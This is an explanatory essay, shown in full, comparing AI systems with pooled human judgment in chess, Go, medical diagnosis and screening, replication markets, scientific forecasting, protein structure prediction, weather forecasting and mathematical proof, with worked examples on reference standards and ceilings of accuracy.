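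From the normal starting position, the best engines probably have almost no room to improve their results. Draws don't prove this, though, because two engines that overlook the same winning idea will also draw with each other, just as forecasters who make the same mistake will agree. Games from set openings show that the engines are not perfect everywhere. My TCEC Experience reports that 47% of games in the season 27 final were draws, and Stockfish's repeated wins there mean that its opponents were still losing positions that a better player could have held, or missing wins.

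The three measures can disagree because a chess game has only three possible results. A player can make many slightly inferior moves and still draw, so engines of different strength may get the same result, but a human who makes one serious mistake loses. Suppose a player has a 5% chance on each move of turning a draw into a loss, and the engine always takes advantage. The player's chance of surviving 60 moves is then less than 5%, and since a draw is worth half a point, the player would score about 2%. This is close to what the ratings imply for the best human.

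### Go and handicap stones

In Go, the weaker player traditionally gets a head start of extra stones on the board. Professionals used this to measure early programs. In 2012 the program Zen beat the Japanese professional Takemiya Masaki with head starts of four and five stones, and in March 2016 it beat Kobayashi Koichi with three. The same month, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, by four games to one with no head start.

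In January 2018 Tencent's program Fine Art gave Ke Jie a two-stone handicap and still won, which suggests that the best humans are at least two stones short of perfect play. One game is weak evidence, though, and people handle unfamiliar handicaps badly. In 2017 DeepMind reported that the version of AlphaGo that beat Ke Jie was three stones stronger than the one that had beaten Lee. However, it measured this in games between the two programs, and its team said that the figure did not apply to games against top humans. A program can learn to exploit weaknesses in its predecessor that people don't share.

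In Go, the share of draws can't be used to measure how close play is to perfect. White gets extra points for moving second, and these usually include half a point, which rules out a draw. With perfect play, the same colour would win every game. If Black and White each won about half the games between two programs, at least one program would still be making mistakes that changed the result.

### When human advice stopped helping engines

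Before engines became this strong, a person working with one could beat the engine alone. Kasparov and the World both used engines in 1999, and Nielsen reports that Kasparov thought the World had relied on them too much at one point. Kasparov also praised one of his own advisers for knowing when to ignore the computer. In 2005, two American amateurs using several ordinary computers won an online tournament that allowed any mix of people and engines, beating grandmasters who also had engines.

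By the mid-2020s this advantage no longer showed in the results. The correspondence finalists had strong engines, plenty of time and every reason to look for an improvement, but none had won a game when Tani reported. The advantage probably faded gradually between the mid-2000s and the early 2020s, though these results don't give a precise date. All the finalists use engines, so their draws can't show whether a person still helps an engine avoid the occasional loss.

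A cleaner test would match an engine against the same engine with a human adviser, from openings that give both sides a chance to win. This would be like testing whether a forecast adds anything to a market price. The adviser would have to improve the engine's results, and overruling it can easily make them worse. At the 2017 Go summit, two professionals each alternated moves with their own copy of AlphaGo. One copy proposed resigning after move 198. Its partner, Gu Li, refused, and they lost 22 moves later.

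## Medicine: panels of doctors and signals they cannot see

A game's rules determine who won, but in medicine somebody has to decide what the patient had, and that decision can be wrong. Any estimate of how far AI could improve on doctors therefore depends on the reference standard, which is the test or verdict treated as the correct answer, as well as on which doctors form the baseline.

### Pooling doctors' diagnoses

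Doctors who never speak to each other can diagnose much better as a group than alone. *Comparative Accuracy of Diagnosis by Collective Intelligence of Multiple Physicians* (Barnett, Boddupalli and colleagues, 2019) covers 1,572 teaching cases from the Human Diagnosis Project, a website where doctors and medical students write up cases from their own practice for others to solve. Each solver submits a ranked list of possible diagnoses. For each case, the researchers drew ten solvers at random, picked one to represent individuals, and formed groups of two to nine from the rest.

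They pooled the lists by giving each solver's first diagnosis 1 point, the second 1/2 and the third 1/3, then adding up the points. Suppose one doctor suspects a lung clot and then pneumonia, another suspects pneumonia and then a clot, and a third suspects a heart attack and then a clot. The clot gets 2 points, pneumonia 1.5 and the heart attack 1, so the clot comes out on top, although only one doctor listed it first. An answer counted as correct if its top three diagnoses included one the case's author had in mind.

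| Who made the diagnosis | Cases correct |
|---|---|
| One person | 62.5% |
| Group of two | about 75% |
| Group of five | about 80% |
| Group of nine | 85.6% |

Groups of nine still beat individuals by 19.7 percentage points when the researchers counted only one diagnosis from each person and one from the group, so longer lists don't fully explain the groups' advantage. Groups also beat specialists in the specialists' own fields. On 166 such cases, individual specialists were right 66.3% of the time, pairs of doctors from other fields 77.7% and groups of nine 85.5%.

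In the previous section, a crowd choosing between two moves nearly always chose wrong if each voter had only a 40% chance of being right. A panel of doctors can do better with the same individual accuracy because their wrong answers can be split among many diseases. If nine doctors each have a 40% chance of naming the right disease and there is only one alternative, the majority is right 27% of the time. If their wrong answers are spread evenly over twelve other diseases, the most common answer is right about 82% of the time.

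Yes-or-no readings lack this advantage, and readers often make the same mistakes. In *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), an experiment on cancer diagnosis, people working without AI were right 67.8% of the time on average. Majority voting raised this to 70.5%, about a third of the way to the 75.6% that voters with independent errors would have reached. People who had AI help during the task shared fewer errors, even though they used the same tool, and voting helped them more.

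The cases in the study by Barnett and colleagues were easier than practice in one respect, since each case's writer had already collected the relevant findings. The writer's own diagnosis was also the reference standard, so if 5% of those diagnoses were wrong, even a perfect diagnostician would score only about 95%.

### Adding language models to the group

Zöller and colleagues (2025), in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, found that groups mixing doctors and language models diagnosed written cases more accurately than groups of either kind alone. They attribute this to people and models making different kinds of errors.

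Suppose a panel of doctors and a model are each right on 80% of cases. If they fail on the same cases, combining them doesn't help. If their failures are independent, both fail on only 4% of cases, so a perfect way of choosing between their answers would be right 96% of the time. Nobody has a perfect way of choosing, but pooling their ranked lists of diagnoses captures some of the gain, because whichever one misses a diagnosis may still have ranked it second or third. A model that only ties with doctors can therefore be very useful to them, just as a forecast that is less accurate than a market price can improve the price when the two are combined.

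Models can also be pooled with each other. *Combining Insights From Multiple Large Language Models Improves Diagnostic Accuracy* (2024) reports that this improved accuracy on 200 of the cases that Barnett and colleagues used. Pooling also takes less work now. A doctor on Barnett's team scored every answer by hand, whereas *Automating hybrid collective intelligence in open-ended medical diagnostics* describes software that matches differently worded diagnoses and pools them. The researchers ran it on 1,333 cases.

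### Microsoft's system against individual generalists

In October 2026, Microsoft published a *Science* study of MAI-DxO, a system that diagnoses patients step by step. *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives the main results.

| Cases | MAI-DxO | Physicians with reference materials | Physicians without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 304 complex cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* | 83% | 36% | 22% |

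On more typical emergency department cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%.

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, describes the test. The doctor or AI starts with two or three sentences about a patient and then asks questions or orders tests. A language model with the full case file reveals only what was requested. If the file lacks a test result, the model invents a plausible one, because replying "not available" would hint that the test was irrelevant. Another model grades the final diagnosis from 1 to 5, and a 4 or 5 counts as correct. Doctors who checked a sample of the grades mostly agreed with them, and when they disagreed, they usually found the model too strict.

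MAI-DxO has one language model play five doctors. One ranks the likely diseases, one picks tests, one argues against the leading theory, one objects to wasteful tests and one checks for errors. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) contrasts this step-by-step approach with most medical AI, which looks at all the findings at once. Most of the system's lead over doctors came from the underlying model. In the 2025 version, OpenAI's o3 scored 78.6% with a simple prompt and 81.9% with the simulated panel, which also cut the average cost of tests from $7,850 to $4,735. Combining the answers of several panels raised the score to 85.5%.

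The doctors in the 2025 version were 21 generalists from the United States and Britain, 17 of them in primary care, with a median of 12 years' experience. They made 764 diagnoses on the 56 newest cases and were right 20% of the time on average, while the best doctor scored 41%. They could not use search engines or other outside help, because the published cases are online. That matters because textbooks and online references added 14 points to the doctors' accuracy in the *Science* study's second set of scores.

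These results show a lot of room above an individual generalist, but they don't measure the room above a panel of specialists, because no panel took part. In a hospital, a generalist with a baffling patient would consult colleagues or refer the patient to a specialist. Nori and colleagues ask whether the right comparison is with one doctor or a hospital's whole team.

The study's data could have supplied a better baseline, since its 764 diagnoses come to nearly 14 per case, enough to pool as Barnett and colleagues did. If each doctor with references had a 36% chance on every case, and wrong answers were scattered over sixteen other diseases, the most common answer among nine doctors would be right about 78% of the time, close to the system's 83%. If every doctor solved the same 36% of cases and nobody solved the rest, pooling would add nothing. The actual gain from pooling must lie between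 these extremes. Specialists would probably do better than either calculation suggests, since many of the cases need knowledge that a generalist never uses.

The gap was smaller on ordinary cases, at 33 points rather than 47. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) describes another 2026 study of emergency cases, in which an OpenAI model working from written records was correct or nearly correct in 67% of cases, against 55% for physicians. The smaller gap on ordinary cases fits the idea that AI's advantage over one doctor is largest on cases outside that doctor's experience, which are also the cases where a second doctor with different experience would help most.

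The journal cases include no healthy patients, so they can't show how often the system would find a disease that isn't there. Microsoft plans a study with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, in which patients will talk to MAI-DxO and researchers will compare its assessments with those of physicians. That would test it on ordinary patients, but the researchers will need something other than the physicians' opinions to determine who was right.

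### When the panel supplies the answers

Many medical AI studies take a panel's verdict as the correct answer. The panel scores 100% by definition, so no system can score higher.

Suppose a panel gives a yes-or-no verdict on 1,000 scans and is right on 900 of them. A perfect system disagrees with the panel on the other 100, so it gets 100 errors in a study that uses the panel's verdicts as the answer key. The table compares the perfect system with two others.

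| Candidate | Truly correct | Score against the panel's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect system | 100% | 90% |
| System that is right 95% of the time, with errors unrelated to the panel's | 95% | 86% |
| The panel itself | 90% | 100% |
| System that repeats the panel's verdict on 98% of scans, right or wrong | 88% | 98% |

The scores rank the candidates almost in reverse order of their real accuracy. A developer using this test to choose a system would pick the imitator, which is worse than the panel, and reject the perfect one. Training a system on the panel's verdicts likewise rewards it for learning the panel's mistakes. Asking the panel twice, as in the third section, would show how much its verdicts vary but not how often it is wrong both times.

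An independent reference standard avoids this problem. A biopsy can show whether a lump is cancer, a patient's later history can show that a doctor missed something, and a second kind of test, such as an ultrasound scan of the heart, can check a conclusion drawn from the first.

Each of these has weaknesses. Doctors usually order biopsies only for patients who already look suspicious. Suppose ten of 1,000 women have breast cancer, radiologists flag seven of them, and an AI flags the same seven and two more. If only the women the radiologists flagged have biopsies, the AI's two extra finds will look like false alarms. Following all the women for a couple of years would probably reveal those two cancers, but also some that began after the scan. A second test has errors of its own, and a person often has to read it.

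### Mammograms: one radiologist with AI against two without

Breast screening provides some of the best evidence because the baseline is already a small panel and the reference standard is largely independent. In Sweden's programme, as in Germany's, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The MASAI trial randomly assigned Swedish women to this double reading or to reading with AI support. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes the AI arm, in which software scored each mammogram for risk. One radiologist read those with low or intermediate scores, and two read those with high scores. The radiologists could also use the software's output when deciding.

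*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of the evidence on AI and clinical reasoning, reports that in the first 80,033 women, reading with AI support found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 and standard reading found 5.1, a difference just short of statistical significance (p = 0.052). *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* gives later figures of 6.4 and 5.0, a gain of 29%, with a 44% lower reading workload for radiologists and no significant rise in false alarms.

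Finding more cancers does not prove that screening is better, because some tumours grow so slowly that they would never have harmed the patient. A better check is the rate of interval cancers, which appear between one screening and the next. This rate was 12% lower in the AI arm, but the difference was not statistically significant. The trial was designed to show that the AI arm was no worse on this measure. Sensitivity, the share of all cancers that screening caught, was 6.7 percentage points higher in the AI arm. Specificity, the share of healthy women correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both arms.

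These figures imply about 1.8 interval cancers per 1,000 women with standard reading and 1.6 with AI. The AI arm found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 at screening but had only about 0.2 fewer interval cancers per 1,000 afterwards. Without AI, many of the extra cancers would therefore have gone undetected until a later screening, or perhaps forever. The European panel thinks the gain is mostly real, because most of the extra tumours were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. Longer follow-up should show whether the AI arm has fewer advanced cancers.

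MASAI tests whether AI adds information to radiologists' judgment, much as one might test whether a forecast adds information to a market price. Radiologists with AI did at least as well as two radiologists, with much less work. The trial can't show how the software would have done alone.

In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025) had radiologists look again at the earlier mammograms of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers, which gives a way to estimate how much room is left for better reading. Even in hindsight, the radiologists found nothing abnormal in 82 of the mammograms (69%). The other 37 had visible signs that the original readers might have missed.

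In Germany, screening with two radiologists caught about 71% of cancers from 2011 to 2016. If the Swiss proportion holds there, someone who never missed a sign that people can see would have caught about 80%, roughly the sensitivity that the MASAI figures imply for the AI arm. This is a rough estimate that combines data from three countries, and hindsight probably makes some signs look plainer than they were. It suggests that perfect attention would bring a useful but limited gain, and that screening can't catch most interval cancers unless the image contains signs that people don't recognise.

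Software does detect a signal in some of those images. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* reports that a commercial program gave its highest risk score to about 45% of the mammograms that preceded interval cancers in Norway. The share of screen-detected cancers with the highest score rose from 87.1% with an older version to 93.5% with a newer one, but the share of interval cancers did not change. Radiologists had already flagged the screen-detected cancers, so the newer version mainly improved at agreeing with them.

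The Norwegian researchers also found that four AI models had nearly the same AUROC, between 0.921 and 0.928. AUROC is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen woman with cancer above a randomly chosen woman without it. The researchers suggest that mammogram software may be reaching a plateau, but the scores could also be close because the models learned from similar images and share blind spots, as Douven's language models did.

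Another kind of test, such as an MRI, would raise the ceiling itself by giving doctors information that no reader of the mammogram had. *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening* describes the ScreenTrustMRI trial, in which AI scored the mammograms of women whom radiologists had already cleared. Women with scores in the top 6.9% could join the trial and were randomly assigned to have an MRI or not. An MRI can confirm that the software was right and the radiologists were wrong, which a panel rereading the same mammograms might never do.

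### Hearts and eyes: information that doctors don't use

An electrocardiogram (ECG) is a cheap, common test that records the heart's electrical activity through electrodes on the skin. Doctors normally diagnose structural heart disease, such as a faulty valve or a weak heart muscle, with an ultrasound scan called an echocardiogram. EchoNext is an AI system that looks for structural heart disease using only the ECG. Its developers trained it on more than a million pairs of ECGs and echocardiograms from over 230,000 patients at eight New York hospitals, according to *Transportability of an artificial intelligence electrocardiography model for structural heart disease*. Its AUROC on patients from that hospital system was 0.852.

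The developers also compared EchoNext with cardiologists, who were right 64% of the time to EchoNext's 77%, according to The Loh Down on Science's *AI’s on Pulse Patrol*. Medical Dialogues' *AI ECG Tool Detects Hidden Heart Disease More Accurately Than Doctors* reports that cardiologists who saw EchoNext's score reached 69%, so they would have done better by always accepting its answer. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) argues for collecting the person's and the machine's judgments separately and then combining them, which avoids this problem.

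The echocardiogram is a separate test, so a system scored against it can beat every cardiologist who reads the ECG. This standard still depends partly on human judgment because, as AJMC (2025) notes, the disease labels rest on clinicians' interpretations. The patients in the training data had all had an echocardiogram, usually because a doctor suspected something, so they may differ from people who have never had one.

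The baseline was again individual cardiologists. If seven cardiologists were each right 64% of the time and made independent errors, their majority vote would be right 78% of the time, slightly more often than EchoNext. A real panel would gain less because cardiologists learn the same signs from the same textbooks, but how much less is unknown. The task was also unusual for them, because in practice a cardiologist who suspected structural disease would order the scan.

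EchoNext's practical value is therefore in deciding who needs a scan. Its developers ran it on more than 84,000 patients who had never had an echocardiogram, without using the results, and estimated that it could have flagged nearly 2,000 hidden cases. In a small pilot, 73% of the participants it rated high-risk had previously unrecognised structural heart disease.

Medical images can hold information that doctors don't use. The clearest proof is a 2018 report by Google researchers that a neural network could tell men from women by photographs of the retina, although eye doctors knew of no reliable way to do so. The task has little medical value, but its reference standard is the patient's recorded sex, which doesn't depend on anyone's reading of the photograph. Similarly, *Artificial Intelligence in Electrocardiography* describes a network trained on more than 500,000 ECGs that predicted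 both age and sex with high accuracy.

Adding more doctors to a panel can't recover a signal that none of them can see. If each is guessing, a thousand eye doctors together will do no better than a coin toss. An AI that finds such a signal can do much better than even the best panel working from the same image.

However, a signal for sex doesn't guarantee a signal for any particular disease. Predictive patterns can also come from the way hospitals collect data. If one hospital sends its sickest patients to a particular machine, a network may learn to recognise the machine. Testing the system at other hospitals is the usual way to catch this.

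### Diagnosis and prognosis

A diagnosis concerns something already true of the patient. A complete enough examination would settle most diagnoses, so better tests can keep raising the ceiling on accuracy. A prognosis is a forecast, and whether it proves right depends partly on events that haven't happened yet, such as an infection next winter or a patient's choice to stop taking a drug.

Suppose 70% of patients with a certain cancer survive for five years. A doctor who gives everyone a 70% chance has an expected Brier score of 0.21. If a genetic test divides the patients into two equal groups, with survival chances of 90% and 50%, the best expected score improves to 0.17. Further tests might improve it again, but no test possible today would bring it to zero, because even a perfect diagnosis of the cancer's present state would leave part of each patient's future undetermined.

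Screening mixes detection with prediction. A tumour that appeared 18 months after a clear mammogram may have been too small to see, or it may not have existed yet. Nobody can tell which from the mammogram alone, and sensitivity counts both as misses. A sensitivity of 100% is therefore probably unattainable, and some of the 69% of interval cancers without visible signs in the Swiss study may not have existed when the mammogram was taken.

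A real prognostic signal can also be weak. Patients whose age the ECG network overestimated had a significantly higher risk of death. Suppose that, over some period, 6% of these patients die and 4% of the others do, and that the two groups are equally large. The first group's risk is 50% higher, which could justify extra check-ups. But compared with predicting a 5% risk of death for everyone, using the ECG improves the expected Brier score by only 0.0001, a hundredth of the room in the first section's worked case.

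Treatment makes prognoses harder to score. If a system warns that a patient has a 40% chance of dying, and doctors respond with intensive care that saves her, the warning looks like a mistake. A system that gave her a 5% chance of dying would get a better score, even if she would have died had doctors relied on it. One remedy is to record the predictions without showing them to the doctors, as EchoNext's developers did in their silent test, though this becomes hard to justify once there is good evidence that the warnings save lives.

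## Science and mathematics: where a whole field is the baseline

Scientists mostly work on questions that nobody has answered yet. The baseline of combined human judgment may be a panel's forecast of an experiment, a field's best method, or a profession's long failure to solve a problem. Researchers can score a forecast against the experiment's result, and they can compare a new method's errors with those of the best existing one. Unsolved problems have no such scale, so the evidence is whether anyone solves them and what share of the attempted problems a method can solve.

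### Betting on whether a finding will replicate

A finding replicates if a second team repeats the study and sees the same effect. Anna Dreber and colleagues (2015) had psychologists trade contracts that paid out if a published finding replicated. Colin Camerer and colleagues ran similar markets on laboratory economics (2016) and on social science experiments from *Nature* and *Science* (2018).

| Studies | Number | Share that replicated | Average market price | Market on the right side of 50% |
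|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology | 41 | 39% | 55% | 71% |
| Laboratory economics | 18 | 61% | 75% | 61% |
| *Nature* and *Science* | 21 | 62% | 63% | 86% |

In economics, the market did no better than someone who bet that every study would replicate. In psychology, the market's prices were too high by 16 points on average. Lowering them all by that amount would have improved the Brier score by 0.16², or about 0.026, more than twice the room in the first section's worked case. But the traders could not have known the size of the correction in advance, and the same correction would have made the later *Nature* and *Science* prices less accurate.

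Even someone who knew which effects were real could not predict every replication, because replications are noisy too. Suppose half the findings are real, a replication detects a real effect 90% of the time, and chance produces a false success in 2.5% of the others. A person who knew the truth would be right about 94% of the time, with a Brier score of 0.057. Traders who have only read the paper cannot be expected to do as well. The markets' 73% accuracy across the 103 studies in the second section therefore leaves at most about 21 points of room, and probably much less.

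### Language models as forecasters of experiments

Xiaoliang Luo and colleagues (2024) tested whether language models could predict neuroscience findings. They took abstracts from the *Journal of Neuroscience* and made a second version of each, with a different but plausible result. Language models and 171 neuroscientists then tried to pick the real one. The models were right 81% of the time on average, and the neuroscientists 63%. Neuroscientists who rated themselves most expert on a topic reached 66%.

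A model trained on the paper could pick the real abstract without predicting anything. Luo and colleagues looked for signs that the models had memorised the real abstracts and found none. Their check is good at catching memorised wording, but it could miss a model that had learned the finding from an earlier preprint. The models did much worse when given only the sentences that differed, without the background and methods, so they were probably not relying only on odd phrasing.

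The human baseline was again individuals. A majority vote of nine neuroscientists, each right 63% of the time, would be right about 80% of the time, matching the models, if their errors were independent, which they probably aren't. In a follow-up, members of the same team combined a person's answer with a model's, giving more weight to the more confident one. The combination did better than either alone.

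Luke Hewitt and colleagues (2024) tested whether OpenAI's GPT-4 could predict the results of survey experiments, in which researchers show people different messages and compare their answers. They collected 70 experiments on representative samples of Americans, with 476 measured effects and more than 105,000 participants, and had GPT-4 simulate the responses. The predicted effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the real ones, at least as high as human forecasters achieved. For unpublished studies, which the model could not have read, the correlation was 0.90. This is better evidence against leaked answers than a test for familiar wording.

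The model did much worse on nine very large studies that each compared many similar treatments, though it still matched or beat the experts who had forecast their results. Part of that drop comes from sampling error, which limits the correlation more when the true effects differ less. If the true effects in a collection of studies vary by about five percentage points and sampling error adds about two, the highest possible correlation with the measured effects is 0.93. If both figures are one point, it is 0.71. A correlation of 0.5 would leave a wide gap below the maximum in the first case and a fairly narrow one in the second.

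### Protein structure: a plateau far below the ceiling

For decades, biologists tried to predict how a protein folds from the sequence of its building blocks. Every two years since 1994, a contest called CASP has tested their methods on proteins whose structures experimenters have worked out but not yet released. The main score, from 0 to 100, measures the share of building blocks that a prediction puts close to the right place.

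On the hardest proteins, the best entrants' typical score stayed around 40 from 2006 to 2016. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold reached nearly 60 in 2018. Its successor reached 87 in 2020, and its median over all the proteins was 92. The organisers regard a score of about 90 as comparable with experimental results. The 2020 system's typical error in the position of a protein's backbone was about one ten-billionth of a metre, less than the width of a carbon atom. The next best entrant's error was nearly three times as large.

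Biologists had good reason to think that predictions of protein structure could still improve a lot after ten years with little progress. Christian Anfinsen had shown around 1960 that an unfolded protein can fold back into its working shape on its own, so its sequence must contain most of the information that determines the shape. Nobody has a similar argument for elections or share prices, where today's facts may not determine the outcome.

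AlphaFold also depended on the field it was measured against, because it learned from the roughly 170,000 structures that experimenters had deposited in a public database. Its gain came from a better method of using what the field already knew, like a better way of combining the same people's forecasts.

### Weather: AI against the European centre

Weather forecasting has a very strong baseline. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs a physics-based model of the atmosphere about 50 times from slightly different starting states. The spread of results across this ensemble gives a probability for each possible outcome.

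Google DeepMind's GenCast produces such ensembles with a neural network. In a 2024 paper, its developers compared it with the centre's ensemble on 1,320 combinations of weather variable, altitude and time ahead. GenCast was more accurate on 97% of them, as measured by a score that extends the Brier score to quantities such as temperature. Its advantage was modest for many variables, but the centre took the approach seriously enough to put its own AI ensemble into operation in 2025.

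The AI models also rely on the centre's work. Most learned from its reconstruction of past weather, which combines old observations with a physics model. They also start each forecast from an estimate of the current weather that a physics model helped produce. This reliance affects how much they can improve. In slides for ECMWF, the meteorologist George Craig divides the room for improvement into two parts, which he measures by how many days pass before a forecast loses half its possible value.

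| Forecast | Useful for |
|---|---|
| ECMWF's model | 7 days |
| A perfect model with today's errors in the starting state | 8.5 days |
| A perfect model with an almost perfect starting state | 13 days |

A better model can therefore add about a day and a half, and better knowledge of the starting state can add another four and a half days. Past progress came mainly from better models and better use of observations. According to Craig's slides, the centre's forecasts gained 1.1 days between 2002 and 2018, and new observations account for only about a quarter of that.

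### How far ahead weather can be predicted

Meteorologists believe that tiny errors grow very quickly inside storm clouds and then spread, which would explain why forecasts have a limit at 13 days, however well we measure today's weather. When smaller errors grow faster, each halving of the error in the starting state adds less time to the forecast than the last. If the first halving adds two days, the next one day, the next half a day, and so on, all the halvings together can never add more than four days. If errors instead doubled every two days whatever their size, every halving would add two days, and ten halvings would add 20.

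Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, challenged the long-standing estimate that weather can be predicted only about two weeks ahead. They ran GraphCast, another AI weather model, from 732 start times, two for each day of 2020. For each one, they compared the forecast with the weather that followed and adjusted the starting state slightly to reduce the error. They repeated this many times, first matching two days of weather and then gradually longer periods.

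At ten days, the adjusted forecasts had an 86% lower squared error, or a typical error about 63% smaller. Each of the 732 forecasts improved by at least 77%. In 61 cases that the researchers adjusted over 32 days, a 15-day forecast was as accurate as an ordinary five-day forecast. Forecasts of large-scale pressure patterns stayed useful for 27.5 days.

Nobody could have made these forecasts at the time, because the adjustments used the weather that the forecasts were supposed to predict. They are evidence about which starting states exist, and Vonich and Hakim say that finding such states in real time is an open question. Only the average adjustment resembles a usable correction. Adding it to all the starting states reduced the error by 1% to 2%.

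The adjustments may also have compensated for GraphCast's own faults. The researchers tested this by giving the adjusted starting states to a different AI model, Pangu-Weather. Its squared error at four days fell by 21%, compared with 62% for GraphCast, and some forecasts got worse. Part of the improvement therefore seems to be a real correction of the starting state, but much of it is specific to GraphCast. The test may understate the real correction because Pangu-Weather takes in less of the adjusted information.

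In *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, Selz and Craig give a reason to doubt that GraphCast can settle the question. They started several models from states that differed by a thousandth of today's measurement error and tracked how the forecasts diverged. The physics-based model reproduced the fast growth of tiny errors around storms, and its forecasts had a limit of 12 to 13 days. Some AI models had no limit. Others, including GraphCast, had a limit of roughly 15 to 17 days, but the researchers traced it to numerical noise. They think the AI models never learned how tiny errors grow, because the weather records used to train them contain much larger errors.

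Selz and Craig used one start date for all their runs, and the physics model is itself an approximation. Vonich and Hakim reply that their forecasts matched the real atmosphere, so the growth of small errors may matter less for large-scale weather than meteorologists assumed. It should be possible to test this by running a physics-based model from the adjusted starting states. If those forecasts were also skilful beyond two weeks, that would be strong evidence against the old limit.

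For now, the experiment makes the two-week figure less certain without replacing it. The figure is an estimate from models, so any faults in the models affect it, as with any limit estimated by simulation. Physics World's *How far ahead can we predict the weather?* describes another estimate, of around 129 days. The practical conclusion hardly depends on which estimate is right, because even with a limit of 13 days, the centre's model had nearly as much room left as it had already used.

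### Problems that defeated a profession

The Riemann hypothesis is the claim that all the zeros of a certain function, apart from some well-understood ones, lie on a single line. It determines how evenly the prime numbers are spread, and mathematicians had tried to prove it since 1859.

In August 2026, Anthropic announced that a research version of its model Claude had raised the share of zeros known to be on the line from 41.6% to 67.2%. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* reported that the hypothesis itself was no closer to a solution. In October, an OpenAI model proved that there are no zeros in the outer quarter of the region where they might have been. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a full proof he had made with Claude.

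A year earlier, no score would have shown that this problem was within reach. Mathematicians had failed to prove it for 167 years, and their record would have looked the same whether a proof was just out of range or impossible. Alpöge also worked on it with Claude for months, according to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026), so the result shows what an expert and a model can do together, but not what the model would have done alone.

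Then in early December, Anthropic released a solution to the invariant subspace problem. An operator is a rule that moves the points of a space, and the problem asks whether every well-behaved operator on the standard infinite-dimensional space must map some smaller part of it, other than a single point, into itself. Claude built an operator that does not. Mathematicians had found such operators on other kinds of infinite-dimensional space in the 1980s, but this case had stayed open. *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) notes that two preprints from 2023 had claimed to prove the opposite answer. The formal version of the proof is under 4,000 lines long, so its length does not explain why the problem had been out of reach.

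Famous successes are poor evidence of how often such attempts work. On 6 October, OpenAI released papers on 372 open problems, which allow a partial estimate. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model had attempted about 4,000 problems and that OpenAI counts 63% of the 372 as fully solved, which is about 6% of all the problems attempted. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took computing equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate the cost of that computing at $100 to $1,000.

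A price that low suggests the profession's real baseline on many open problems was a handful of people who had each tried for a while. The mathematician Javier Gómez-Serrano makes a related point in Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). He and his colleagues used Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve on 67 problems, slightly improving the best known result for 23 and matching it for 36. He thinks an expert could have found any one of the improvements in a few months; few experts would spend that long on each of the 23 problems.

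Sometimes mathematicians had already solved a problem but lost track of the answer. Of 32 AI solutions to problems posed by Paul Erdős, 14 were in earlier papers, according to Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026). The field had failed to combine its own knowledge, much as a plain average of forecasts ignores the evidence behind each one, so these 14 solutions don't show room above what mathematicians know.

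### Why cheap checking matters

Suppose a model proves a hard theorem in only one of every 1,000 attempts. If a computer can check each attempt quickly, 5,000 attempts give a 99% chance of at least one correct proof, and the user can discard the rest. If a human expert needs a week to check each one, finding the first correct proof will take about 20 years on average. And if the checker wrongly accepts just 1% of bad proofs, it will accept, on average, about 50 bad proofs and five good ones from the 5,000 attempts.

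Lean, a programming language first developed in 2013, gives mathematicians a checker of this kind. An author writes every step of a proof as code, and a small program checks that each step follows from the last. Alpöge's proof runs to 17 million lines, and written versions exceeded 250,000 pages. No referee could have read it, but volunteers verified it within a day.

The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports four successful checks: the formal statement is the Riemann hypothesis, the code compiles, the code proves that statement and not a similar one, and several independently written checkers accept the proof. Two of the checkers come with proofs that they cannot accept a false proof.

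People still have to check that the formal statement matches the theorem a paper claims, and this check can go wrong. Novaknown reports that about 38 of 290 machine-checked files in OpenAI's October release did not state the theorem their paper claimed. OpenAI also withdrew three papers within a day over a sign error. A certificate also doesn't explain why a theorem is true, so mathematicians can rely on Alpöge's result today but may need years to understand why it holds.

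Forecasting has no equivalent of Lean. A system could write 5,000 forecasts of an election, but no test could identify the best one before the votes were counted, and a single election result would hardly identify it afterwards. This is a large part of why AI surpassed the whole mathematical profession on some problems in the same year that it matched ten Pro forecasters.

Problems whose solutions are easy to check can still go unsolved. P versus NP, the question of whether every such problem is also easy to solve, was still open in early December 2026. So were most of the 4,000 problems that OpenAI's model attempted. Mathematics also has a limit, because the usual axioms can neither prove nor disprove some statements, and settling those would require new axioms.

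### Problems that someone has already solved

Lists of open problems are a peculiar sample because they contain only questions that people have failed to answer. First Proof, a project run by research mathematicians, instead uses problems that somebody has solved but whose solutions are not yet published. According to First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026), mathematicians submitted problems with proofs of at most 12 pages, the organisers chose ten, and each system had one attempt at each without human help. About 30 experts then graded the answers without knowing which system had written them.

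| System | Correct out of 10 | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil, which consults models from several companies | 9 | $1,888 |
| OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra alone | 7 | $36 |
| Humanize, built on the open-weight model Kimi K3 | 0 | about $2,000 |

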